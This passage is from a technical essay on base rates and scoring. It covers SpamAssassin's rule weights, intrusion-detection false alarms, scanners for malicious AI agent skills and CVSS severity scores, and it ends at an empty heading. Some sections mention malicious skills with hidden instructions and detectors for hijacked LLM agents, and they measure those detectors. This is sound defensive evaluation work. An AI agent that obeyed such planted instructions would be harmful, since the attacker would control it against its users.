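f = bias − bias × S ÷ 5 = −bias × (S − 5) ÷ 5

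Because y comes from the logistic function, f is the logarithm of the odds y ÷ (1 − y). At 5 points f is zero, so the odds of spam are even. Each further point adds −bias ÷ 5 to the log-odds, whatever the message's score. With the assumed bias of −4, each point adds 0.8, or about 3.5 decibans, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. The probability of spam is 1.8% for a message with no points, 83% for one with 7 points and 98% for one with 10.

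To answer Graham's question, a score fitted in this way is log-odds on another scale, where a score of 5 corresponds to log-odds of zero. It is the sum of weights of evidence from the first section, except that the program chooses all the weights together, so it doesn't have to assume that the rules are independent. It still assumes that each rule adds the same amount whatever other rules fired.

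### Odds in the training mixture

These odds apply to the perceptron's training mail, which Stern deliberately skewed to reduce false positives. The program adds extra copies of legitimate messages that look like spam. By default, a legitimate message that sets off n rules goes into the training set 1 + 2n times, while a spam message goes in once.

Each legitimate message that sets off six rules counts 13 times in the training set. If the fit is perfect, even odds for such messages in the training set mean 13 spam messages for every legitimate one in the original collection, a 93% probability of spam. For messages that set off a single rule, even odds mean 3 to 1, or 75%. Five points therefore stand for different probabilities in different messages, and no single correction would undo this. SpamAssassin's code also groups messages that set off the same rules, and it gives the group of legitimate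 messages that set off none only one place in the training set, however large the group is. The fitted odds for messages that set off no rules therefore mean very little.

The share of spam in the original collection depended on who volunteered and on the age limits the developers set for mail, not on what arrives in a typical inbox. For version 3.3.0, they used legitimate mail up to 38 months old but spam only up to six months old.

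Graham's probabilities have similar problems. Graham doubled the count of every word in legitimate mail to avoid false positives, and used trial and error to set the lowest and highest probabilities a word could have, 1% and 99%. The 99.97% for "sex" and "sexy" was also calculated as if the two words were independent, although they probably often appear in the same messages. However, Graham wrote that rule-based filters were right in many details and lacked only a disciplined way to combine evidence, and Stern more or less provided one 17 months later.

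### The return of the genetic algorithm

SpamAssassin later dropped the perceptron. *3.2.0 rescoring*, a SpamAssassin work log from early 2007, describes runs in which the perceptron gave many rules either zero points or the highest score allowed. One rule that fired on 14.7% of spam and on no legitimate mail got zero. The developers found and fixed a bug in their scripts, but the problem came back.

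Judging from the code, a positive bias is a possible cause, though the log doesn't confirm it. Stern's conversion only works if the bias is negative. If the bias became positive, the weights for the lowest and highest allowed scores would swap, and each update would move a rule's weight from one limit to the other. The scores would then be zero or the maximum, as they were in 2007.

The developer in charge went back to the genetic algorithm. With the word filter on and the network tests off, the perceptron's best run had missed 5.51% of spam, with a false positive rate of 0.12%. The genetic algorithm took eight hours, but it missed only 3.29% of spam, with a false positive rate of 0.08%, and needed no manual adjustment. SpamAssassin's developers eventually used it for all four sets of scores, and again for version 3.3.0.

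Current releases appear to use the genetic algorithm too. The 2019 version of *generate-new-scores*, the script that scores rules for updates, runs it, and the statistics that come with version 4.0.2 are in the format that the algorithm's program prints. The score file still has a comment crediting a perceptron, but this is probably a leftover. Version 4.0.2, released on 30 August 2025, was still the latest release in June 2026.

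This weakens the reply to Graham. The genetic algorithm's penalty is zero whether a spam message has 6 points or 25, so the search doesn't tie points above the threshold to the odds that a message is spam. The scores may still rank messages well, but someone would have to calibrate them before reading 8 points as a probability.

Rules reach users separately from the program. Volunteers check the rules against their mail every day and include the network tests on Saturdays, according to SpamAssassin's *Nightly Mass-Check Runs*. SpamAssassin's *Rule Promotion and the sa-update Backend* explains that an automatic job uses the previous day's results each night to decide which new rules are accurate enough to publish.

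In a 2009 discussion, *generate new scores for 3.3.0 release*, SpamAssassin's developers estimated that these routine runs gave new scores to only about half the rules. The older rules kept their scores until the next full rescoring. The developers feared that if a few volunteers took a week off, the change in the mail collection could distort the whole set of scores, and one of them reported that scores from routine runs already swung quite a bit. The 2019 script stops unless it has at least 150,000 spam messages and 150,000 legitimate ones, with at least ten contributors for each kind. To collect that many, it accepts legitimate mail up to seven years old, but spam only up to two months old.

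### Limits on the fit

The developers restrict the scores the program can assign. SpamAssassin's draft for a public scoring contest modelled on the Netflix Prize lists these restrictions.

The program can't give a negative score to a rule that looks for spam, or a positive score to one that looks for legitimate mail. Without this limit, it might give a spam rule negative points because that improves the fit. Such a score could be statistically right, since a second hit can sometimes weaken the evidence, as the first section showed. But spammers can read the scores and would trigger the rule on purpose. Large negative scores are risky even for rules that detect legitimate mail. In SpamAssassin's *Some negative scores too low in 2.50 evolved scores* (2003), a contributor suggested dividing the negative points among more rules so that no single rule would be an easy way past the filter.

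No fitted rule may score more than 5 points, because the developers don't want one rule to mark a message as spam by itself. The limit also keeps the weights more even, which can make evasion harder.

Each rule also has its own maximum score, proportional to its purity, which is the probability that a message is spam if the rule fires. This restricts the scores only mildly, and the program still has to find the right score below the maximum. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, a rule with a purity of 99.9% has a likelihood ratio of 999, or 30 decibans, and one with a purity of 90% has a ratio of 9, or 9.5 decibans. The second rule's evidence is less than a third as strong, but its maximum is only a tenth lower.

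SpamAssassin's developers lock a rule's score if the rule fires often on both spam and legitimate mail, or if its behaviour depends too much on a user's settings. They also lock the word filter's scores, to avoid confusing users. The filter's highest category is worth 3.5 points when the network tests are on, so a message in that category still needs points from other rules to be marked as spam. The developers also set scores by hand for two overlapping lists of approved senders. The smaller list is a subset of the larger one, so its members get both deductions, 2 points for the larger list and a further 3 for the smaller.

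In the rescoring for version 3.2.0, the program could adjust 590 rules, and 70 were locked.

### Rules that rarely fire

If a rule fires on less than 0.01% of all messages (100 in a million), the program sets its score to zero, and the filter doesn't run it. The developers say there is too little data to estimate a score for such a rule, and that it would hardly change the results. More than a hundred rules in the score file have a score of zero, including one for disguised spellings of "mortgage". If a spammer revives an old trick, the filter may therefore have no active rule to detect it.

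If the developers want a rare rule to count, they have to lock it and choose the points themselves. They did this with their "we dare you" rules, which looked for patterns that had not yet appeared in the collected mail. The score file lists four of them at 2.5 points each, all since switched off.

The program can fit poor scores to rare rules, as it did in the 2007 rescoring. An outside service sorts trustworthy mail servers into low, medium and high trust. The program gave low trust −0.698 points and medium trust −0.498, although mail from a medium-trust server should be safer. It fitted no score for high trust, probably because too few messages came from such servers. A member of the service's project pointed this out, and the score file now has hand-set values of −0.7, −2.3 and −5 for low, medium and high trust respectively.

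Ignoring rare rules makes sense for spam, since one more unwanted advertisement does little harm. But the cost function counts only points and messages, so a message that steals a bank password adds as much to it as an advertisement with the same score. A rule for rare but serious attacks would therefore get little or no weight from the fitting, even if it were perfectly accurate.

Scanners for agent skills would hit this limit immediately. In the survey cited earlier, 157 of 98,380 skills were malicious. A rule that caught 5% of the malicious skills and never fired on a harmless one would fire on about eight skills, or 0.008% of the total, and SpamAssassin's procedure would set its weight to zero. Developers can collect malicious skills separately, as Yang and colleagues did, but their 886 are far fewer than the 150,000 spam messages the script requires. With so few examples, equal weights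 may be safer than fitted ones.

### Error rates on changing mail

According to the comment in the score file, the developers aim for about one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages, or 0.04%, at the threshold of 5. They fit the scores to a random 90% of the messages and test them on the rest, as SpamAssassin's *Running the GA to generate scores* describes. The table compares three sets of published statistics, from Apache in 2009, from Apache in 2019, and from SpamAssassin's *stats-set1*, which comes with version 4.0.2. All three are for score set 1, which SpamAssassin's *Running the Perceptron to generate scores* defines as having network tests on and the word filter off. The last three columns show results for the held-out messages.

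| Statistics | Messages used for the fit | Share legitimate | False positive rate | Missed spam | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 805,755 | 5.9% | 0.44% (26 of 5,975) | 0.46% | 229 |
| 2019 | 1,152,664 | 47.1% | 0.09% (64 of 67,798) | 8.07% | 974 |
| Version 4.0.2 | 624,642 | 33.1% | 2.86% (741 of 25,907) | 13.38% | 30 |

None of the three meets the target. The 2019 scores came closest, with one false positive in about 1,060 legitimate messages. The 2009 scores produced one in 230, and those in version 4.0.2 one in 35. The word filter helps, but even with it on, the best false positive rate in the 2007 rescoring was 0.08%, twice the target. Still, a "spam" verdict is strong evidence by the standards of skill scanners. Its likelihood ratio was 30 in the worst of these files, compared with 3 for SkillSpector's "do not install" verdict in Yang and colleagues' test.

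The table doesn't show how the filter's accuracy changed over time, because each run used different mail. The 2009 collection had so little legitimate mail that its false positive rate depends on just 26 misclassified messages, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.28% to 0.64%. The later runs did not penalize false positives less. The weighted totals in the files imply that, after adjusting for the numbers of messages, an excess point on legitimate mail was penalized 5 times as heavily as a missing point on spam in 2009, and 10 times as heavily in the other two runs.

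A better comparison uses the same rules and points on different mail. Each file gives results for an older base set of rules, which the 2019 script takes from version 3.3.0. On the held-out mail from 2019, the base set had a false positive rate of 0.35% and missed 22.0% of spam. In the file for version 4.0.2, the figures are 2.14% and 63.2%. If the base set was the same, as seems likely, its false positive rate rose sixfold though its scores had not changed. In that case, the mail, the volunteers' sorting or the outside lists that the network tests use must have changed. The newer rules and scores missed 13.4% of spam, compared with 63.2% for the base set, which shows how quickly rules become less effective.

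Sorting errors may explain part of the rise. Legitimate messages that a filter flags by mistake are usually borderline cases. In 2009 and 2019, the false positives in the mail used for the fit averaged 6.3 and 6.5 points, not far above the threshold. In the file for version 4.0.2 they averaged 13.6 points, more than the 10.8 average for spam. Some of these messages could well be spam that volunteers had misfiled as legitimate. SpamAssassin's script already leaves out one volunteer's files because the legitimate mail in them seemed to contain a lot of spam. Such mistakes can also harm the scores. The genetic algorithm heavily penalizes each misfiled message as a false positive and lowers the points of the rules that caught it, so the filter misses more real spam.

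Held-out messages can't reveal every problem, because they come from the same volunteers as the rest. In all three files, the error rates on held-out mail were close to those on the mail used for the fit, so the program had not overfitted. But the scores could still be wrong for people whose mail was hardly represented. During the 2009 rescoring, a contributor noticed that one rule fired on 90% of the legitimate Japanese mail in the collection, and two others on 52% and 44%. The genetic algorithm had given all three fairly high scores because there was too little Japanese mail to affect the fit. SpamAssassin's developers changed the rules, and two days later none of the three fired on that contributor's legitimate mail.

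## Intrusion detection: why the base rate decides what an alarm is worth

More than half of the messages in each of the three SpamAssassin collections above were spam. An intrusion detection system searches a computer's logs or network traffic for signs of an attack, which are far rarer. Stefan Axelsson worked out the consequences in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and in a longer article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

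Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its computers write about 1,000,000 audit records a day, which are log entries of what users and programs did. Attackers attempt perhaps two intrusions a day, and each one affects about ten records, an estimate based on an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave. So 20 of the million records belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Precision then follows from Bayes' rule:

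precision = base rate × recall ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

For a detector that catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, this gives:

0.00002 ÷ (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) = 0.67

Two alarms in three are real. If recall is 70%, which Axelsson considered more realistic, 0.00002 × 0.7 = 0.000014 replaces 0.00002 in both places, and precision drops to 58%. Counting events gives the same results. Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so the site has 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, and the detector raises about one false alarm a day. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and precision would be 2% at best. Lowering recall from 100% to 70% therefore reduces precision by about 8 percentage points, while a hundredfold increase in the false positive rate reduces it by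 about 65.

An alarm at this site needs a likelihood ratio of 50,000, or 47 decibans, just to be as likely real as false. The highest ratio among the SpamAssassin results was 974, or 30 decibans.

Axelsson wanted at least half of the alarms to be real because too many false ones could make the people who answer them stop trusting the system. There were no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would lose trust in a device long before half its alarms were false. Axelsson adds that security specialists have long known that an attacker should try to get past an electronic alarm during normal operation, when guards are more used to false alarms.

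Several detectors with published test results had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for the imagined site. A few came close to the target, including the best system in a test for the US military research agency DARPA. But that test used simulated traffic, and recall fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks. False positives did not rise, but Axelsson suspected this was because the harmless traffic had stayed the same.

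### Records, sessions and computers

Error rates depend on what counts as one item, which researchers call the unit of analysis. The table below shows this for one detector applied to Axelsson's million records. The detector flags every record of an intrusion and, at random, 1 in 100,000 of the others. The table also groups the records into invented sessions of 1,000 records each and by 50 invented computers. A session or computer counts as flagged if the detector flags any of its records.

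| Unit | Units a day | With an intrusion | Base rate | False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.002% | 0.001% | 10 | 67% |
| Event of 10 records | 100,000 | 2 | 0.002% | 0.01% | 10 | 17% |
| Session | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 1% | 10 | 17% |
| Computer | 50 | 2 | 4% | 18% | 9 | 19% |

The base rate is 2,000 times higher for computers than for records, but this helps little because the false positive rate rises too. Precision falls from 67% to 17% because the 20 real alarms merge into two, while the ten false ones stay separate because they are scattered over the day. Axelsson's target of 1 in 100,000 applies to events, so a developer who met it per record would send the security officer ten false alarms a day instead of one.

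Grouping alarms raises precision if false alarms bunch together more than real ones do, for example when a nightly backup sets off the same rule hundreds of times. The security firm FireEye surveyed large companies and found that 64% of alerts were redundant.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, repeated the exercise for network packets. A network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, a figure from 2011, handles about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, a rate Erbacher considered typical or even optimistic, it produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine 12 an hour, so the network would need about 36,900 analysts on every shift. Erbacher notes that the problem is smaller if the detector flags sessions instead of packets. If each session had 100 packets and the detector wrongly flagged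 0.37% of sessions, the network would need about 370 analysts per shift, which is still far too many.

Erbacher also found that papers define "false alarm rate" in conflicting ways. Some use it for the share of harmless events that a detector flags, and others for the share of alarms that are false. For Axelsson's detector with perfect recall, the rate is 0.001% by the first definition and 33% by the second.

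Detection rates for agent skill scanners also depend on the unit counted. *SkillSecurer* (2026) distinguishes the share of infected skill files in which a scanner finds anything at all from the share of planted attacks it locates. Most earlier studies report something like the first, so a scanner gets credit for detecting a malicious skill even if it flagged only a harmless line elsewhere in the file.

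### A measure that includes the base rate

Gu, Fogla and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability*, proposed a single number that combines recall, false positive rate and base rate:

C = I(X;Y) ÷ H(X)

X is 1 if an event is an intrusion and 0 if not, and Y is 1 if the detector raises an alarm and 0 if not. The entropy H(X) measures how uncertain one is about X before seeing the detector's output. With a base rate B, it equals −B log B − (1 − B) log(1 − B). The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average amount by which the output reduces that uncertainty. C is therefore 0 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one.

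A longer technical report, *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability*, gives an example with a base rate of 1 in 100,000. A detector that misses 10% of intrusions and flags 10% of harmless events has a C of 0.14. Reducing the misses to 1% raises C to 0.18, but reducing the false positives to 1% instead raises it to 0.31.

C can still be higher for a detector that few analysts would want. Gu and colleagues compared two detectors on web traffic in which about 1 packet in 100,000 belonged to an attack. PAYL, which looks for unusual packet contents, caught 10.6% of the attack packets and flagged 0.07% of the harmless ones, for a C of 0.033. The rule-based system Snort caught only 1.2% of the attack packets, partly because the attack tool was designed to evade it, but its false positive rate was about 1,000 times lower. Its C was only 0.008. By Axelsson's formula, however,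 about 15% of Snort's alarms were real, compared with 0.15% of PAYL's.

Gu and colleagues wanted to avoid subjective estimates of how serious a missed attack or a false alarm is. But they acknowledge in their slides that the logarithm works as a cost function, so C has a fixed trade-off between the two errors built in. They also describe a version with adjustable weights for sites that know how serious each error is for them.

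### How common malicious skills are

Applying Axelsson's formula to agent skills requires a base rate, and published figures for the share of skills that are malicious range from less than 0.2% to about 17%.

The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early February 2026 (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). It found 341 malicious skills, or 12%, and traced 335 of them to one campaign. Most told users to install malware presented as a prerequisite. By 16 February the registry had more than 10,700 skills and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones, just under 8%. The highest figure comes from another security company, Bitdefender, which found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks, according to Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42.

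*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the survey that SkillSpector's README cites, covers 31,132 skills from two other marketplaces in December 2025. A scanner found a high-severity pattern, such as obfuscated code or hidden instructions, in 5.2% of them. Liu and colleagues consider these patterns strong signs of malice, but the 5.2% isn't a count of malicious skills because, as they write, their scanner can't reliably separate malice from carelessness. The true share of malicious skills could also be higher, because they had to leave out 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, and malicious skills are more likely to be deleted.

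The figure of 0.3% comes from Koc, Paz and colleagues. In their snapshot of ClawHub on 31 May 2026, 206 of the 67,453 skills had a "malicious" verdict. A language model produced nearly all the verdicts, and Koc and colleagues say they do not present them as an estimate of prevalence. Another 25,504 skills had a "suspicious" verdict. If a tenth of those were also malicious, the share would rise to about 4%.

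*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), the survey cited in earlier sections, reports an even lower share of malicious skills, 0.16%. This count is probably too low, because the survey checked only 4,287 candidates with suspicious patterns and so missed any malicious skills that matched no pattern. On the other hand, Yang and colleagues could confirm only 95 of 157 reportedly malicious skills. If these are the survey's 157, as the matching number suggests, the share would be 0.10%.

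The two ClawHub figures, 12% and 0.3%, differ by a factor of about 40, mostly because the registry grew. Between February and the end of May, the number of skills grew 24-fold, while the number known to be malicious fell by a factor of 1.7. Koi had given ClawHub a list of its finds for removal, so the 206 malicious skills in the later count may be mostly different ones. The rate also depends on the unit counted. Koi sorts its 341 malicious skills into four groups by campaign or technique. Counting each group once, along with the 2,516 other skills, gives 4 in 2,520, or 0.16%.

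### One scanner at different base rates

In the test on 140 skills, Cisco's scanner without a language model had a recall of 0.91 and a false positive rate of 0.55. The table shows what these rates would mean for 10,000 skills.

| Source of the base rate | Share malicious | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 140-skill test set | 57% | 5,214 | 2,357 | 69% |
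| Koi, early February 2026 | 12% | 1,089 | 4,844 | 18% |
| Liu and colleagues | 5.2% | 475 | 5,214 | 8% |
| Koc and colleagues | 0.3% | 28 | 5,483 | 0.5% |

At Koi's base rate, where 12% of skills are malicious, the scanner would need a false positive rate of about 12% for half of the skills it flags to be malicious. If only 0.3% of skills were malicious, it would need a false positive rate of 0.28%, about 200 times lower than its rate in the test. A clean result is more reliable than a flag at Koi's base rate, since only 2.6% of the unflagged skills would be malicious.

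The base rate can also change which scanner is best. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tests scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus engines, had the lowest recall of the four scanners in the table below, but it flagged only four of the benign skills.

| Scanner | Recall | False positive rate | Precision on the benchmark | Precision at 12% | Precision at 0.3% |
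|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% | 81% | 36% | 1.3% |
| Cisco with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 71% | 26% | 0.8% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 93% | 65% | 4% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 97% | 40% |

Sentry had the best overall score on the benchmark, an F1 of 88.6%. With the same error rates on a registry the size of ClawHub in May, it would flag nearly 16,000 harmless skills to find about 200 malicious ones. VirusTotal would flag about 70 harmless skills and find 44 malicious ones. VirusTotal had only four false positives on the benchmark, too few for a firm estimate. Its precision at a 0.3% base rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 71%, but even 20% is far better than Sentry's 1.3%.

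### When no one knows the base rate

A developer who can't know the base rate can report precision for a range of base rates, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends. In its example, a defence against impersonation stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of honest interactions. Its precision is 48% if 1% of interactions are attacks, but 8% if only 0.1% are. Checking only high-value decisions, such as large payments, can raise the base rate among the decisions checked.

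The curve depends on only one number from the test, the likelihood ratio of a flag. Multiplying the base-rate odds by this ratio gives the odds that a flagged input is an attack. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a detector's precision as 0.893, 0.431 and 0.070 when there are 9, 99 and 999 harmless inputs for every attack. All three figures correspond to a ratio of about 75.

This works only if recall and the false positive rate stay the same when the base rate changes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests this assumption on detectors that read the record of an AI agent's tool calls and judge whether an attacker has taken control. One detector had an AUC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every real one. But this figure depends on the share of harmless sessions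 that are hard to tell from attacks ("hard negatives"), which was 27% in the test. Precision would be 11.7% if no harmless sessions were hard negatives and 3.9% if all of them were.

The same detector failed on a second benchmark, where it flagged 22.5% of hijacked runs and 22.4% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so a flag gives almost no information about whether a run was hijacked, and precision is about equal to the base rate.

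If a scanner outputs probabilities, its developer can adjust them for a new base rate. The evidence in an item has the same likelihood ratio in both places, so only the starting odds change:

new odds = old odds × new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds

Suppose a scanner calibrated on the 140-skill test set gives a skill a 90% probability of being malicious, which is odds of 9. The base-rate odds were 80 to 60, or 1.33, in the test set and 341 to 2,516, or 0.136, on ClawHub in early February. The skill's odds on ClawHub are therefore 9 × 0.136 ÷ 1.33 = 0.92, a probability of 48%. At May's base rate of 0.3%, the probability is 2%. The adjustment subtracts the same amount from every skill's log odds, 10 decibans for February and 26 for May, so the ranking doesn't change.

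### Estimating the base rate from the flags

A registry that has scanned all its skills knows what share of them the scanner flagged. Some of the flagged skills are malicious and the rest are false positives:

flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the base rate gives:

base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen formula and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Gu and colleagues derive the same equation to estimate the share of live traffic that is intrusions.

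If the Cisco scanner from the 140-skill test flagged 58% of a registry, the estimate would be (0.58 − 0.55) ÷ (0.91 − 0.55), or about 8%. But the 0.55 comes from only 60 benign skills, and the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 67%. The estimate would be 19% if the true rate were 50%, and −6%, which is impossible, if it were 60%. Rounding a negative result up to zero would hide that at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

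The formula divides by the difference between recall and the false positive rate, so it magnifies errors when the two are close. For the Cisco scanner, an error of one percentage point in the false positive rate shifts the estimate by more than two points. If recall equals the false positive rate, as it nearly did for the hijack detector on the second benchmark, the flag rate can't be used to estimate the base rate.

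When attacks are rare, the base rate is hard to estimate even with a better scanner. At a base rate of 0.3%, the Cisco scanner's flag rate would be only about 0.1 percentage points higher than if no skills were malicious. Measuring its false positive rate that precisely would require labeling about 950,000 harmless skills, many times more than ClawHub had. With VirusTotal's rates from *MalSkillBench*, the estimated base rate could still fall anywhere from below zero to 0.6%, because a false positive rate based on those four false positives is uncertain.

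The formula also needs error rates that hold for the registry in question. A researcher can avoid this by labelling a sample from the registry itself, including items that the scanner did not flag. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) did this for software that provides tools to AI agents. One person checked 294 of the scanner's findings, 42 from each of seven classes, and 120 files in which it had found nothing. Of the findings, 56% were real, though for command injection it was only 17%. Two of the 120 unflagged files had a real problem, a miss rate of 1.7%. With figures like these, the base rate is:

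base rate = flag rate × precision + (1 − flag rate) × miss rate

If a scanner flagged 10% of files, for example, and 56% of those had a real problem, the flagged files would contribute 5.6 percentage points to the base rate and the unflagged files 1.5. But that second figure rests on only two problems found among 120 unflagged files. The true share of unflagged files with a problem could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5.9%, so they could contribute between 0.5 and 5.3 points.

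## CVSS and EPSS: a severity formula beside a probability forecast

Attackers use only a small share of known software flaws, so companies have to decide which ones to fix first. The usual guide is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, a global association of security response teams, maintains CVSS and also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a daily forecast of which flaws attackers will try to exploit in the next 30 days. CVSS scores come from expert judgement, while EPSS uses a model fitted to records of attacks.

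### The version 3.1 formula

An analyst scores a flaw by answering eight multiple-choice questions. The set of answers is the flaw's *vector*, and each answer except the one about scope stands for a fixed number. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists these numbers, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gives the formula in *CVSS v3.1 Equations*.

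Suppose a web server has a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control of it with a single request:

| Question | Answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Over the network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of availability | High | 0.56 |
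| Scope (does damage cross a security boundary?) | Unchanged | Selects the formula |

The score is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56)] = 5.87

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

base score = 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, rounded up to 9.8

Scores of 9.0 and above are "critical". This was the most common vector in the database in January 2021, with 9,979 of the 73,446 flaws scored under version 3.1.

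The expression in square brackets is a noisy-OR, so each additional kind of loss adds less. The flaw would score 7.5 if attackers could only read data, 9.1 if they could also change it, and 9.8 if they could also shut the server down. Noisy-OR is meant for probabilities, but 0.56 isn't a probability. If the scope changes, the formula uses different constants and adds a multiplier of 1.08 and a term raised to the 15th power.

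The CVSS formula was fitted to opinions about severity, much as SpamAssassin's scores were fitted to sorted mail. In 2014 and 2015, the group that maintains CVSS sorted a set of real flaws into five levels of severity. Mathematicians working under contract then looked for a formula that would put each flaw's score in the right range. They couldn't find one that did so for every flaw, and the worst miss was 0.5 points. The maintainers did not publish the data needed to repeat the exercise.

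### Multiplying categories

Jonathan Spring and others at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute have criticised CVSS since 2018. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) says that the maintainers never justified the formula, either formally or empirically. The answers to CVSS's questions are ordered categories. They rank an attack over the internet as easier than one that needs physical access, but don't measure how much easier. The formula assigns these two answers the values 0.85 and 0.2, then multiplies them by equally unexplained numbers for other questions. In an earlier paper, the critics compared this to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6".

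The number assigned to each answer can change which flaw gets fixed first. If the attack on the web server worked only when a victim clicked a link, the answer "user interaction required" would count as 0.62, and the score would be 8.8. If the attacker needed an ordinary user account instead, that would also count as 0.62 and give 8.8, so the formula treats a click and an account as equally large obstacles. If a click counted as 0.5, the score for that flaw would be 8.2, and a company ranking flaws by score would first fix the one that requires an account.

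Spring later helped Mell and colleagues test the formula. They chose 66 vectors that covered 90% of the flaws in the database, and 12 experts from the maintainers' group compared them in pairs. For each pair, an expert chose one of five answers, from "much less" to "much greater" severity. A voting procedure merged the 12 rankings into one, and a program searched for the scores closest to CVSS that agreed with the combined ranking. The CVSS scores differed from these scores by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most, and 65 of the 66 were in the right severity band.

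Mell and colleagues agree with the critics that such arithmetic is usually invalid, but consider it acceptable if people use the scores only to rank flaws. Their test supports using the scores to rank flaws by the maintainers' own opinion of severity, but it doesn't compare the scores with attacks or damage, and it leaves out 2,430 less common vectors. The method also favours CVSS somewhat, because many sets of scores would fit the merged ranking and the program picks one close to CVSS.

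Mell and colleagues explain that the 0.5 points is only the largest distance between a hand-rated flaw's score and the range it should have been in. Spring and colleagues, among the critics, had mistaken it for a margin of error, so that a score of 8.9 would be "really" 60% high and 40% critical.

### Version 4.0

The developers of version 4.0 dropped the formula. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), they sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups, and experts compared the groups to rank them by severity.

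Six sets of conditions determine a flaw's group. The first has three levels, according to Debian's code for the calculation. A flaw is at level 0 if the attacker can work over the network and needs no privileges or action from a victim. It is at level 2 if the attack requires physical access or if none of those three conditions holds, and at level 1 otherwise. The web server flaw is at level 0, and its two variants, one requiring a click and the other an account, are at level 1. A table gives a score for each combination of levels, and the calculator adjusts scores slightly within each group.

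The order now comes from direct comparisons, which answers much of the complaint about multiplying categories. But the scores still express expert opinion about severity, and the exact numbers remain a convention. CERT/CC, the institute's centre for coordinating responses to flaws, has added version 4.0 to its own software. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* gives a rating, such as "high" or "critical", but no number.

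### Severity read as risk

The critics also argue that too many organisations take the base score as the risk a flaw poses to them, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. The security standard for payment cards even uses a CVSS score of 4.0 as a pass mark, as FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 mentions.

The maintainers answer that the base score measures severity only. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* also states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The base score assumes a reasonable worst case, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding information about current threats and the user's own systems.

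This is a fair answer to the charge that the formula is wrong, but it doesn't help much in practice. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification explains that version 4.0 fills in the most severe values for threat and environment if a user adds nothing. So a flaw that nobody has ever attacked gets the same score as an otherwise identical one that criminals use every day.

### Different analysts, different scores

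The CVSS formula gives consistent scores only if people rate the same flaw in the same way. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users online and asked them to assess common types of flaw. They disagreed about the attack vector, user interaction and scope, even for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser. In a follow-up survey, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% of this group gave different severity ratings than before. Participants said an assessment takes about five minutes on average.

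Disagreement over one answer can move a flaw into another severity band. The most common vector for cross-site scripting scores 6.1, which is "medium". An analyst who decides the victim doesn't have to do anything gets 7.2, which is "high".

Even the maintainers' experts were not always consistent. One of the 12 in Mell and colleagues' test did the whole exercise twice and reversed the order of about 285 of the 2,145 pairs (13.3%). Another ranked everything backwards by mistake, which the team noticed only because the results were so far from everyone else's.

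### A forecast that can be wrong

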